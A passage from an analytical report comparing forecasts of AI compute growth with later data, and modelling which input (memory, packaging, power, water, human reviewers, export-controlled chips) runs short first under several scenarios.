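| Power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 0.1–10 times |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 0.5–25 times |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 0.3–1,000 times |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 15–500 times |

Epoch AI thought power was the constraint most likely to limit AI growth first, followed by chips. It also thought power would be easier to expand than chip production, because many companies can build power plants but few can make advanced chips.

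### Data and latency

Larger models need more training data. Epoch AI used the Chinchilla rule, under which developers train a model on about 20 tokens for each of its weights. Training takes about six calculations per weight per token, so a run on D tokens needs

calculations ≈ 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 × D²

A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 800 trillion tokens. The indexed web holds around 500 trillion, and the largest known training sets in 2024 had about 15 trillion. Images and video could add several hundred trillion more. After allowing for growth, quality and repeated use, Epoch AI estimated that between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion tokens would be available. The computing needed rises with the square of the data, so this 50-fold range in tokens produces a several-thousandfold range in the largest run the data could support.

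Developers can also have AI models write training data. Epoch AI left this out of its estimate but thought it would roughly double the computing a training run needs. Developers who made up for a data shortage this way would therefore need more chips and power.

Latency is the delay while chips exchange results. Training has to finish each batch of data before starting the next, and each layer of the model adds a delay that extra chips can't remove. Epoch AI calculated that, counting only delays inside a server, the largest model a developer could train in nine months would have 700 trillion weights. Training it would take about 230 million batches, at a tenth of a second each. Delays between servers lower this limit, and larger batches raise it. Even the low end of Epoch AI's final range is 15 times the size of the forecast run, so latency is unlikely to matter before 2030.

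### What separate ceilings leave out

Several limits together can be stricter than any one of them. Suppose power and chips each have a 70 percent chance of allowing a given training run. If the two are independent, the chance that both allow it is only 49 percent. If they are perfectly correlated, it stays at 70 percent. Epoch AI assumed a correlation of 0.5 between growth in power and in chip production, because companies that invest in one will probably invest in the other.

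Two of the other correlations appear to have the wrong sign. Epoch AI explains that if power or chips are scarce, developers will train for longer to compensate. Slower growth in supply should then go with longer runs, which is a negative correlation, but the study lists both correlations as positive 0.5. If the model used those values, it made the bad cases too bad and the good cases too good, which would widen the range more than it would move the middle.

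The power estimate also covers only the United States, while the chip estimate covers the whole world. A company that trained partly in the Gulf or Europe would have more power than the estimate includes. Correlations can't capture how companies respond to prices either. A firm short of power might pay for gas turbines, and Epoch AI calculated that power would cost only about 40 percent as much as the chips in 2030. It still used the utilities' forecasts, so its power ceiling is better read as a cautious estimate than as a physical limit.

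### Later forecasts

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, predicted that the world would have 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027. Dean expected packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to limit growth in chip production to about 1.65 times a year. He also expected chips to become 1.35 times as efficient each year, so the total would grow about 2.25 times a year.

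Other forecasts extended past trends without modeling supply in detail. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), based on a dataset of more than 500 systems, projected that the leading system in June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts. Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, forecast that the largest training run in 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. They warned that this much power might not be available, especially at the upper end of the range. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, forecast that installed computing would grow by a factor of 2.3 each year.

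Bengio and colleagues were more cautious in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They considered it plausible that AI progress would slow because of limits such as data or energy, continue at its current pace, or speed up if AI accelerated research. This describes the uncertainty fairly, but almost any result would fit it.

Two other forecasts were bolder, one of spare computing capacity and the other of a limit on growth. In 2024 the consulting firm BCG estimated that generative AI would use only about 34 percent of the AI computing supply by 2028. A DRAM shortage would cap AI's growth at about 15 gigawatts, according to an estimate from January 2026.

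### Sold, installed and running

Checking these forecasts requires separate figures for the chips sold in a year, the total sold so far, and the chips that are running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. Installation takes time, so only 12 to 16 million were probably running.

There is no comparable published total for 2026, but growth rates allow an estimate. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI has measured since 2024, companies would buy about 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026, bringing the total to 53 million. Multiplying the 2025 total by Li's growth factor of 2.6 gives 52 million.

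| Year | Dean: made in the year | Epoch AI: sold in the year | Dean: total | Epoch AI: total sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5 million | 5 million | 8.5 million | 7 million |
| 2025 | 11 million | 13 million | 18 million | 20 million |
| 2026 | 25 million | 33 million (projected) | 40 million | 53 million (projected) |

If the delay between sale and use is still three to six months, about 33 to 42 million will be running at the end of 2026.

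The projection could be too high. Epoch AI saw signs that growth was slowing further, but these were not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Sales can jump when new chips arrive. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled from the previous quarter to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026.

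Lists of known data centers can't supply the missing total because they leave out too many sites. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites, which together had an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing.

### How the forecasts have done

Dean's forecast has been close so far, though a little low. Part of its accuracy is luck, because Dean's total for 2024 was about a quarter higher than Epoch AI's, which made up for underestimating growth in 2025.

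The target of 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 now looks easy to reach when measured by chips sold. If quarterly sales stopped growing after 2026, the total sold would still reach about 98 million. If sales kept growing 2.5 times a year, the total would be about 136 million, of which some 85 to 108 million would be running.

Dean was less accurate about power, forecasting 15 gigawatts for the end of 2025 and 29 for the end of 2026. Epoch AI estimates about 30 gigawatts for the end of 2025. Dean assumed that a facility needs about 750 watts per H100-equivalent, while Epoch AI's totals imply around 1,500. Some of the gap may come from how much cooling and other overhead each figure includes.

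The 2024 study also seems to have set its power ceiling too low. It implied that American AI data centers would grow from 3 gigawatts in 2023 to about 6.5 in 2025. If the United States has half of the world's AI capacity, as Epoch AI and EPRI assumed, its data centers had about 15 gigawatts in 2025. Even if a third of that was cooling and other overhead that the 3-gigawatt figure left out, the remaining 10 gigawatts or so is well above the forecast.

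Epoch AI and EPRI thought worldwide AI capacity could plausibly exceed 100 gigawatts by 2030. Reaching that level from 30 gigawatts would take growth of only 27 percent a year. If installed computing keeps growing 2.6 times a year and chips become 40 percent more efficient each year, capacity would pass 100 gigawatts around the end of 2027.

Single sites have also grown faster than *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projected. In spring 2026 the largest known site, Amazon's in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1.1 gigawatts of power. The record for a single site would have to double about every 17 months to reach the paper's projection of 9 gigawatts by June 2030, but it has recently doubled every 10 months.

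Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest AI data center had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The estimate rests on ten record-setting observations, and allowing for errors in the data, growth could be anywhere from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year. Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than SpaceX's Colossus 2, with 1.1 million H100-equivalents, until the second half of 2027. That forecast still held in November 2026, when Epoch AI again called Colossus 2 the largest. Meta's Hyperion, the biggest site planned for January 2028, would have 3.7 million H100-equivalents. The trend would reach about 5.3 million by then, so even current plans imply slightly slower growth.

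It is too early to judge the forecast of a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ calculations by the end of 2030. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, released in mid-2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, which was ahead of the path in the 2024 study. Runs would have to roughly triple in size each year from there to meet the forecast. Companies now rarely disclose the size of their runs, so a larger one may already have taken place.

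Chips are unlikely to prevent such a run. OpenAI could use about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, four times as many as a year earlier. At that pace, it would have 20 million by late 2027, though not all for one run.

But the leading companies can't outgrow the rest of the industry for long. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20 percent of the world's running AI computing at the end of 2025. If they started at 20 percent and quadrupled their computing each year while the world total tripled, they would have about 80 percent within five years. For them to keep quadrupling after that, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. Money could therefore become the limit before 2030. The 2024 study set aside the question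 of whether companies would be willing to spend enough.

### Announcements counted as capacity

Forecasters often use announced projects as evidence of future supply. The 2024 study based its upper figure for a single campus partly on reports that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a 5-gigawatt site called Stargate. Epoch AI's June 2026 data includes eight sites under the Stargate name, and only Abilene had any computing capacity at the latest observation. Some of the other seven were due to open within months, so having no capacity yet doesn't mean a project has failed, but adding up the announcements would have greatly overstated what OpenAI could use.

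Dean's forecast avoided most of this problem by starting from chip production. A company can announce a campus before it has power or customers, but sellers record chip sales in their accounts. However, those records don't show whether the buyer has a powered building for the chips.

### Memory supply

The 2024 study and Dean's forecast both included high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but neither traced its effects on ordinary DRAM. Epoch AI noted in 2024 that much of the growth in HBM came from converting DRAM production lines, but its model didn't limit how long that could continue. The supercomputer trend and the forecast with EPRI had no separate estimate for memory.

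This omission has not yet made the forecasts of computing capacity too high, because AI companies outbid phone and PC makers for memory.

The estimate that DRAM would cap growth near 15 gigawatts was too low, even on the most generous reading, that this was the most the industry could add in a year. At about 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, roughly what a B300 needs with cooling and other equipment, the 33 million H100-equivalents projected for 2026 would need about 26 gigawatts. Not all of those chips will be running by December, but their makers did get the memory for them. A cap based on AI's existing share of DRAM holds only if AI companies can't get a larger share.

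Dean considered logic wafers very unlikely to limit AI chip production before 2028, but TSMC's most advanced processes were already in short supply by the third quarter of 2026.

### Too little allowance for inference

The 2024 study assumed that a company could devote 80 percent of its computing to training in 2030, leaving 20 percent for inference. It expected companies to spend equally on both in any given year, but training to keep growing fourfold each year, so running last year's models would need only about a fifth of this year's chips. That estimate assumes that people use AI no more than the previous year's training budget would suggest.

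A year later, Epoch AI and EPRI estimated that training, experiments and inference each took about a third of AI's power. If only a third of a company's power went to its largest training run, the study's 8 gigawatts would fall to 3.3. That would allow a run of about 10²⁹ calculations, half the forecast size. With runs growing fourfold a year, they would reach a halved limit only six months sooner, so even a large error in this assumption has little effect on the date.

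BCG's estimate had a larger error of the same kind. By the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were using 20 to 30 percent of the world's operating AI computing capacity, and the AI labs at Google and Meta were using perhaps another 15 percent. Those five companies alone had therefore probably reached BCG's 34 percent two years early, although some of their computing went to research. The price of renting AI chips also rose about 30 percent in early 2026, which would be surprising if two-thirds of the supply were free for other uses.

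Demand for inference was difficult to predict because it depends on how useful the models become. Forecasters could not have predicted from trends in chip production that Anthropic's annualized revenue would rise from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, largely because of demand for coding agents.

### Human review

None of these forecasts included human review. That omission was reasonable for forecasts of how many chips companies could install, but it matters more when forecasters also predict what the chips will accomplish. Dean, for example, estimated that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6 percent of its computing power to run a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person.

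If speed translated directly into output, those copies would do 50 million workdays of research every day. At a company with 5,000 researchers, each would have 10,000 workdays of output to check per day. In Dean's scenario, AI systems would presumably do most of the checking. Without reliable AI checking, the company would have to use most of the research unreviewed or run far fewer copies than its chips allowed.

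## Which limit is reached first under different scenarios

The first limit on AI growth depends on where the growth happens and what people use AI for. In each case, the time-to-bind formula uses each input's headroom and the growth of need and supply to calculate which input runs short first. Repeating the calculation with that shortage fixed shows which input runs short next.

A dagger (†) marks an illustrative number, one assumed for the calculation rather than measured. Dates that depend on these numbers are also illustrative.

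### Memory stays short through 2027

In this case, present trends continue. Need and supply refer to a year's new chips and the sites to run them.

| Input | Headroom, end of 2026 | Need grows | Supply grows | Headroom, end of 2027 | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 0.7† | 2.0 times† | 1.6 times† | 0.56 | 2–4 years |
| Packaging | 0.9† | 2.0 times† | 1.8 times† | 0.81 | About 1 year |
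| Advanced logic | 0.95† | 2.0 times† | 1.8 times† | 0.86 | 2 years or more |
| Powered sites | 1.2† | 1.8 times† | 1.5 times† | 1.0 | 2.5–10 years |

Memory is the first limit throughout, and packaging is the second. If memory makers could fill every order, the industry could build 29 percent more chips at the end of 2026, and 45 percent more a year later, before packaging became the limit. Powered sites would run short at the end of 2027, before a company that applied for a grid connection today could get one.

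*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) also treats memory as the limit. It calculates how many Nvidia GB300 chips the projected HBM shipments for 2025 to 2027 could supply.

Chip designers could make packaging the first limit instead of memory by using less memory per chip. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia is reducing the memory in its flagship chip for 2027 because of rising costs and limited supply. If every designer cut memory by a quarter†, packaging would be the first limit for only about four months, because memory supply grows more slowly than packaging supply. Keeping packaging as the first limit until the end of 2027 would require a cut of about 31 percent.

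### Long-context agents grow tenfold a year

If the number of agents quadruples† in a year and each works with 2.5 times† as much text, the bandwidth needed to read their caches grows tenfold. The number of calculations grows more slowly, perhaps fivefold†, because most of the text is already in the cache.

Suppose also that bandwidth and calculation speed both start with headroom of 1.5†. If total bandwidth keeps growing 4.1 times a year and total calculation speed 2.6 times, bandwidth runs short after about five and a half months and calculation speed after about seven and a half. Relieving the bandwidth shortage would therefore gain only two months. Speculative decoding would gain even less, since it saves bandwidth by doing more calculations. New chips take months to make and install, so operators would need to order them before they noticed a shortage.

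The limits are reached in the opposite order if agents keep opening new documents instead of returning to cached ones. If the number of calculations also grew tenfold, calculation speed would run short in less than four months.

There might be no shortage if the work per token fell fast enough. Li found that agentic inference capacity grew 4.6 times in a year, so work per token would have to fall by 54 percent a year to keep up with tenfold yearly growth in tokens. Companies may have cut it by more than that in the year to May 2026, but longer texts would make such a cut harder to repeat.

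Demand can also grow much faster than tenfold. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson measures use by OpenAI's researchers at the prices customers pay. If use doubled every month for a year, it would grow 4,096-fold, and headroom of 1.5† would last about three weeks. That rate is possible for a small group with first claim on a company's chips, but not for all users.

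### Factories catch up in 2028, but the grid doesn't

In this case, the new memory and chip factories meet demand from January 2028, and total computing grows 2.5 times† a year. If chips become 1.4 times† as efficient each year, power demand grows about 1.8 times a year.

| Input | Headroom, January 2028 | Need grows | Supply grows | Runs short after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connections | 1.2† | 1.8 times | 1.3 times† | 7 months |
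| Generation at peak hours | 1.3† | 1.8 times | 1.2 times† | 8 months |
| Memory and chips | 1.2† | 2.5 times† | 2.5 times† | Never |

Grid connections are the first limit. Faster approvals would help for only about a month before power plants could no longer meet demand in the busiest hours. Data centers would help much more by cutting their use during those hours. If that doubled the spare generating capacity at peak times, the capacity would last almost two and a half years.

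On-site gas plants would relieve both limits, but developers may wait years for turbines and face objections from neighbors. In a March 2026 Gallup survey cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*, 71 percent of American adults opposed building AI data centers in their area.

More efficient chips could postpone the power shortage. Epoch AI reports Nvidia's claim that its Rubin design delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of Blackwell. If every existing chip were a Blackwell† and every new one matched that claim in real use, demand for power would grow by a factor of only 1.28 in 2028, slightly less than supply, and there would be enough power connections until early 2030. If the real gain were half as large, connections would run short around the end of 2028.

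### Many campuses in one hot, dry region

Suppose a region has ten† campuses, each with 100 megawatts† of computing, and the number of campuses that developers want doubles† every year. With evaporative cooling, each campus needs 115 megawatts† of power and 1 million gallons of water per day (MGD)† at its peak. With dry cooling, each needs 130 megawatts† and almost no water. The water utility can supply 12 MGD† and the grid 1,725 megawatts†, and neither can expand within the year†.

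Headroom is 1.2 for water and 1.5 for power, so the region reaches its water limit first, at 12 campuses, after about three months. Developers can then switch to dry cooling, but the grid has only 345 megawatts left, enough for two more campuses. Power stops growth at 14 campuses, less than three months after water would have.

| Cooling | Campuses the region can support |
|---|---|
| Dry cooling only | 13 |
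| Evaporative until water runs out, then dry | 14 |
| Evaporative, with enough water for every campus | 15 |

Unlimited water would add only one campus, which is little to show for a new water source that could take 20 years to develop.

Power would be the first limit if the grid could supply less than 1,380 megawatts, or if officials banned evaporative cooling in new buildings, as Southern Nevada has done.

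This case is worse than national estimates suggest because a heat wave probably pushes neighboring campuses to their highest water use on the same day. If a planner assumed these peaks would fall on different days and counted each campus as only 0.75 MGD†, the utility might approve 16 campuses and then need 16 MGD on the hottest day, a third more than it can supply.

### A person signs off every consequential result

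Checking one million† results a day at ten minutes† each takes about 167,000 hours, or nearly 28,000 people each checking for six hours† a day. European law rarely requires this much checking.

The table compares four ways of checking, assuming that 5 percent† of results contain a serious mistake and that people catch every mistake† in what they check. The second row uses the 26 percent time saving from the trial on debt cases. The last row uses the rates for the best AI code reviewer in the tests described earlier, which caught 55 percent of wrong patches and rejected 6 percent of correct ones.

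| Policy | Results people check each day | Reviewers needed | Serious mistakes released each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| People check everything | 1,000,000 | 27,800 | 0 |
| People check everything, with AI help | 1,000,000 | 20,600 | 0 |
| People check one result in ten, at random | 100,000 | 2,800 | 45,000 |
| AI checks everything, people check what it flags | 82,000 | 2,300 | 22,700 |

Automated screening needs fewer people than random checks and lets through half as many mistakes, but it breaks the rule because people never see most results. It also depends on AI reviewers doing as well on other work as they did on code.

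If 40,000† qualified reviewers are available, review has headroom of 1.44. If the number of results grows by a factor of 3† a year and the number of reviewers by a factor of 1.3†, review becomes the first limit after about five months. Faster checking would delay this to nine or ten months. If computing has headroom of 1.3† and grows by a factor of 2.6 a year, it becomes the second limit after 22 months.

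If a company checks only one result in ten, computing, not human review, would run short first, because the company would have enough reviewers for more than three years. It can change its sampling rule in a day, but adding reviewers takes a long time if they need a professional qualification.

One million results a day may be a low estimate. Li and Bye calculate that computing produced over two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models. If 100 million† agents each produced one consequential result a day†, checking every result would take 2.8 million people.

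### China under export controls

Export controls give China a different mix of limits from the United States. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China ahead in energy and the "G7+" countries dominant in semiconductors. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72 percent of the world's AI computing since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself.

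Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia is probably one of China's largest AI data centers. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings can use, then estimates which chips Huawei had available when each one opened. The campus has about 81,000 H100-equivalents (90 percent range 36,000 to 141,000), which is 7 percent of the capacity of the largest site, Colossus 2.

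The cooling equipment at Huawei's Horinger campus could support 286 megawatts of computing across four buildings. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* counts only 170 megawatts in use, partly because one building isn't open yet. It also assumes that 76 percent of racks are occupied, the reported rate for the surrounding district. If that rate applies to the campus, about a quarter of its racks are empty. A shortage of chips or customers could explain this.

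Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, describe China's industry as largely free of power constraints. They say that companies there routinely build 100-megawatt sites in under a year, and they put the country's total data center capacity at more than 24 gigawatts.

Official figures also suggest that China has plenty of power. Yicai's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026) reports that China had 4,160 gigawatts of generating capacity at the end of October, about 409 gigawatts (10.9 percent) more than a year earlier. Three-quarters of the increase was solar and wind. At Horinger's rate of 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, all the AI chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026 would need less than 2 gigawatts, before cooling. Power plants also ran for 8 percent fewer hours on average in the first ten months than a year earlier. This may indicate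 spare capacity, but a larger share of solar and wind would also lower the average. National totals also can't rule out local grid shortages.

Memory is the first limit for Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, but only 240,000 of them with Chinese HBM. About 750,000 will use a slower kind of memory, and the rest will use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei had to make all 1.5 million chips with Chinese HBM, it would have enough for only 16% of them.

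The second limit is the performance of each chip. Epoch AI separates Nvidia's lead over what Huawei could produce with Chinese HBM alone into two parts:

| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing produced | About 200 times | About 100 times |

Chinese memory makers are expanding quickly, but more memory would help Huawei less than it seems because the company can't use TSMC's most advanced processes. In 2028, even smuggled HBM equal to ten times† Huawei's domestic supply would raise its output only to about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

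Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. In September, Everlyn and colleagues expected these companies' overseas leases to approach 4 gigawatts by 2029. That could support 2.5 million H100-equivalents if all of it were for AI and each H100-equivalent needed 1.6 kilowatts, as Epoch AI's figures for Amazon's New Carlisle site imply. By comparison, Huawei might make 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 using only Chinese HBM.

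The American rule of November 19, 2026 targets this route. BIS (2026), the export-control bureau of the US Commerce Department, says the rule is meant to stop companies from using foreign data centers to get around limits on chip shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that suppliers need a license if they know a data center will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is roughly 760 H100s, or less than 1 percent of Horinger's capacity. Linked sites count together toward the threshold, and data centers that already exceed it have 90 days to get a license.

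The effects of the rule and of direct exports both depend on how many licenses the government grants. A January 2026 rule lets officials consider sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. One million† H200s would provide more computing power than Huawei's 2026 output of about 880,000 H100-equivalents, and they come with their own HBM. At that scale, licenses would matter more than Chinese memory production.

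Power would become the first limit only if China could get far more chips. To match Nvidia's expected 2026 output of 23 million H100-equivalents with chips as inefficient as Horinger's, China would need about 48 gigawatts, excluding cooling, which is twice its current data center capacity.

### How one shortage causes another

A shortage of chips raises the need for power because operators keep older, less efficient chips running. Suppose an operator has older chips that provide 200,000† H100-equivalents of computing and use 1.5 kilowatts† per H100-equivalent. They need 300 megawatts, while newer chips that use 0.8 kilowatts† per H100-equivalent would need 160 megawatts for the same computing.

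In China, even new chips can be inefficient. Horinger's next building would add about 37,000 H100-equivalents and 135 megawatts, or 3.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with 2.1 at the campus now. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) pointed out that Huawei's planned 2026 chip would be less powerful than its best existing one. Epoch AI thinks Huawei made the processor dies smaller so that more of them would work, because China's factories have more trouble with large dies.

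A shortage of power can increase demand for new chips. An operator that can't get more than 300 megawatts can replace its old chips with about 150,000 B300s and get 375,000 H100-equivalents from the same connection. The upgrade adds 1.2 million HBM stacks to demand. A company with spare power could buy the old chips.

A shortage of chips tends to lead to a shortage of power, and vice versa, which makes it harder to name one bottleneck for the industry. High memory prices may be partly due to slow grid connections, and high power use may be partly due to a lack of new chips.

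Automated review reduces the need for human reviewers but uses more computing. In the sign-off case, computing runs short after 22 months. If AI reviewers add 20 percent† to the computing needed for each result, headroom falls from 1.3 to 1.08 and computing runs short after seven months. Companies might still prefer a shortage of computing to a shortage of human reviewers, because an AI code review costs about 12 cents and a ten-minute human check costs about $14.

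### The six cases compared

The last column gives an observation that would show each case is under way.

| Case | First limit | Second limit | What to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present trends through 2027 | HBM | Packaging | Packaging lines have spare capacity while HBM is sold out |
| Long-context agents grow tenfold a year | Memory bandwidth | Calculation speed | Providers restrict long sessions while processors wait for data |
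| Factories catch up in 2028 | Grid connections | Generation at peak hours | Memory prices fall while new chips wait in storage for powered sites |
| Many campuses in a hot, dry region | Peak water capacity | Power on hot days | The water utility refuses evaporative cooling while the grid still accepts dry-cooled sites |
| Human sign-off on every consequential result | Reviewers | Computing | Finished results wait longer for approval while chips are idle |
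| China under export controls | HBM | Performance per chip | Powered racks stay empty while Huawei sells every chip it can make |
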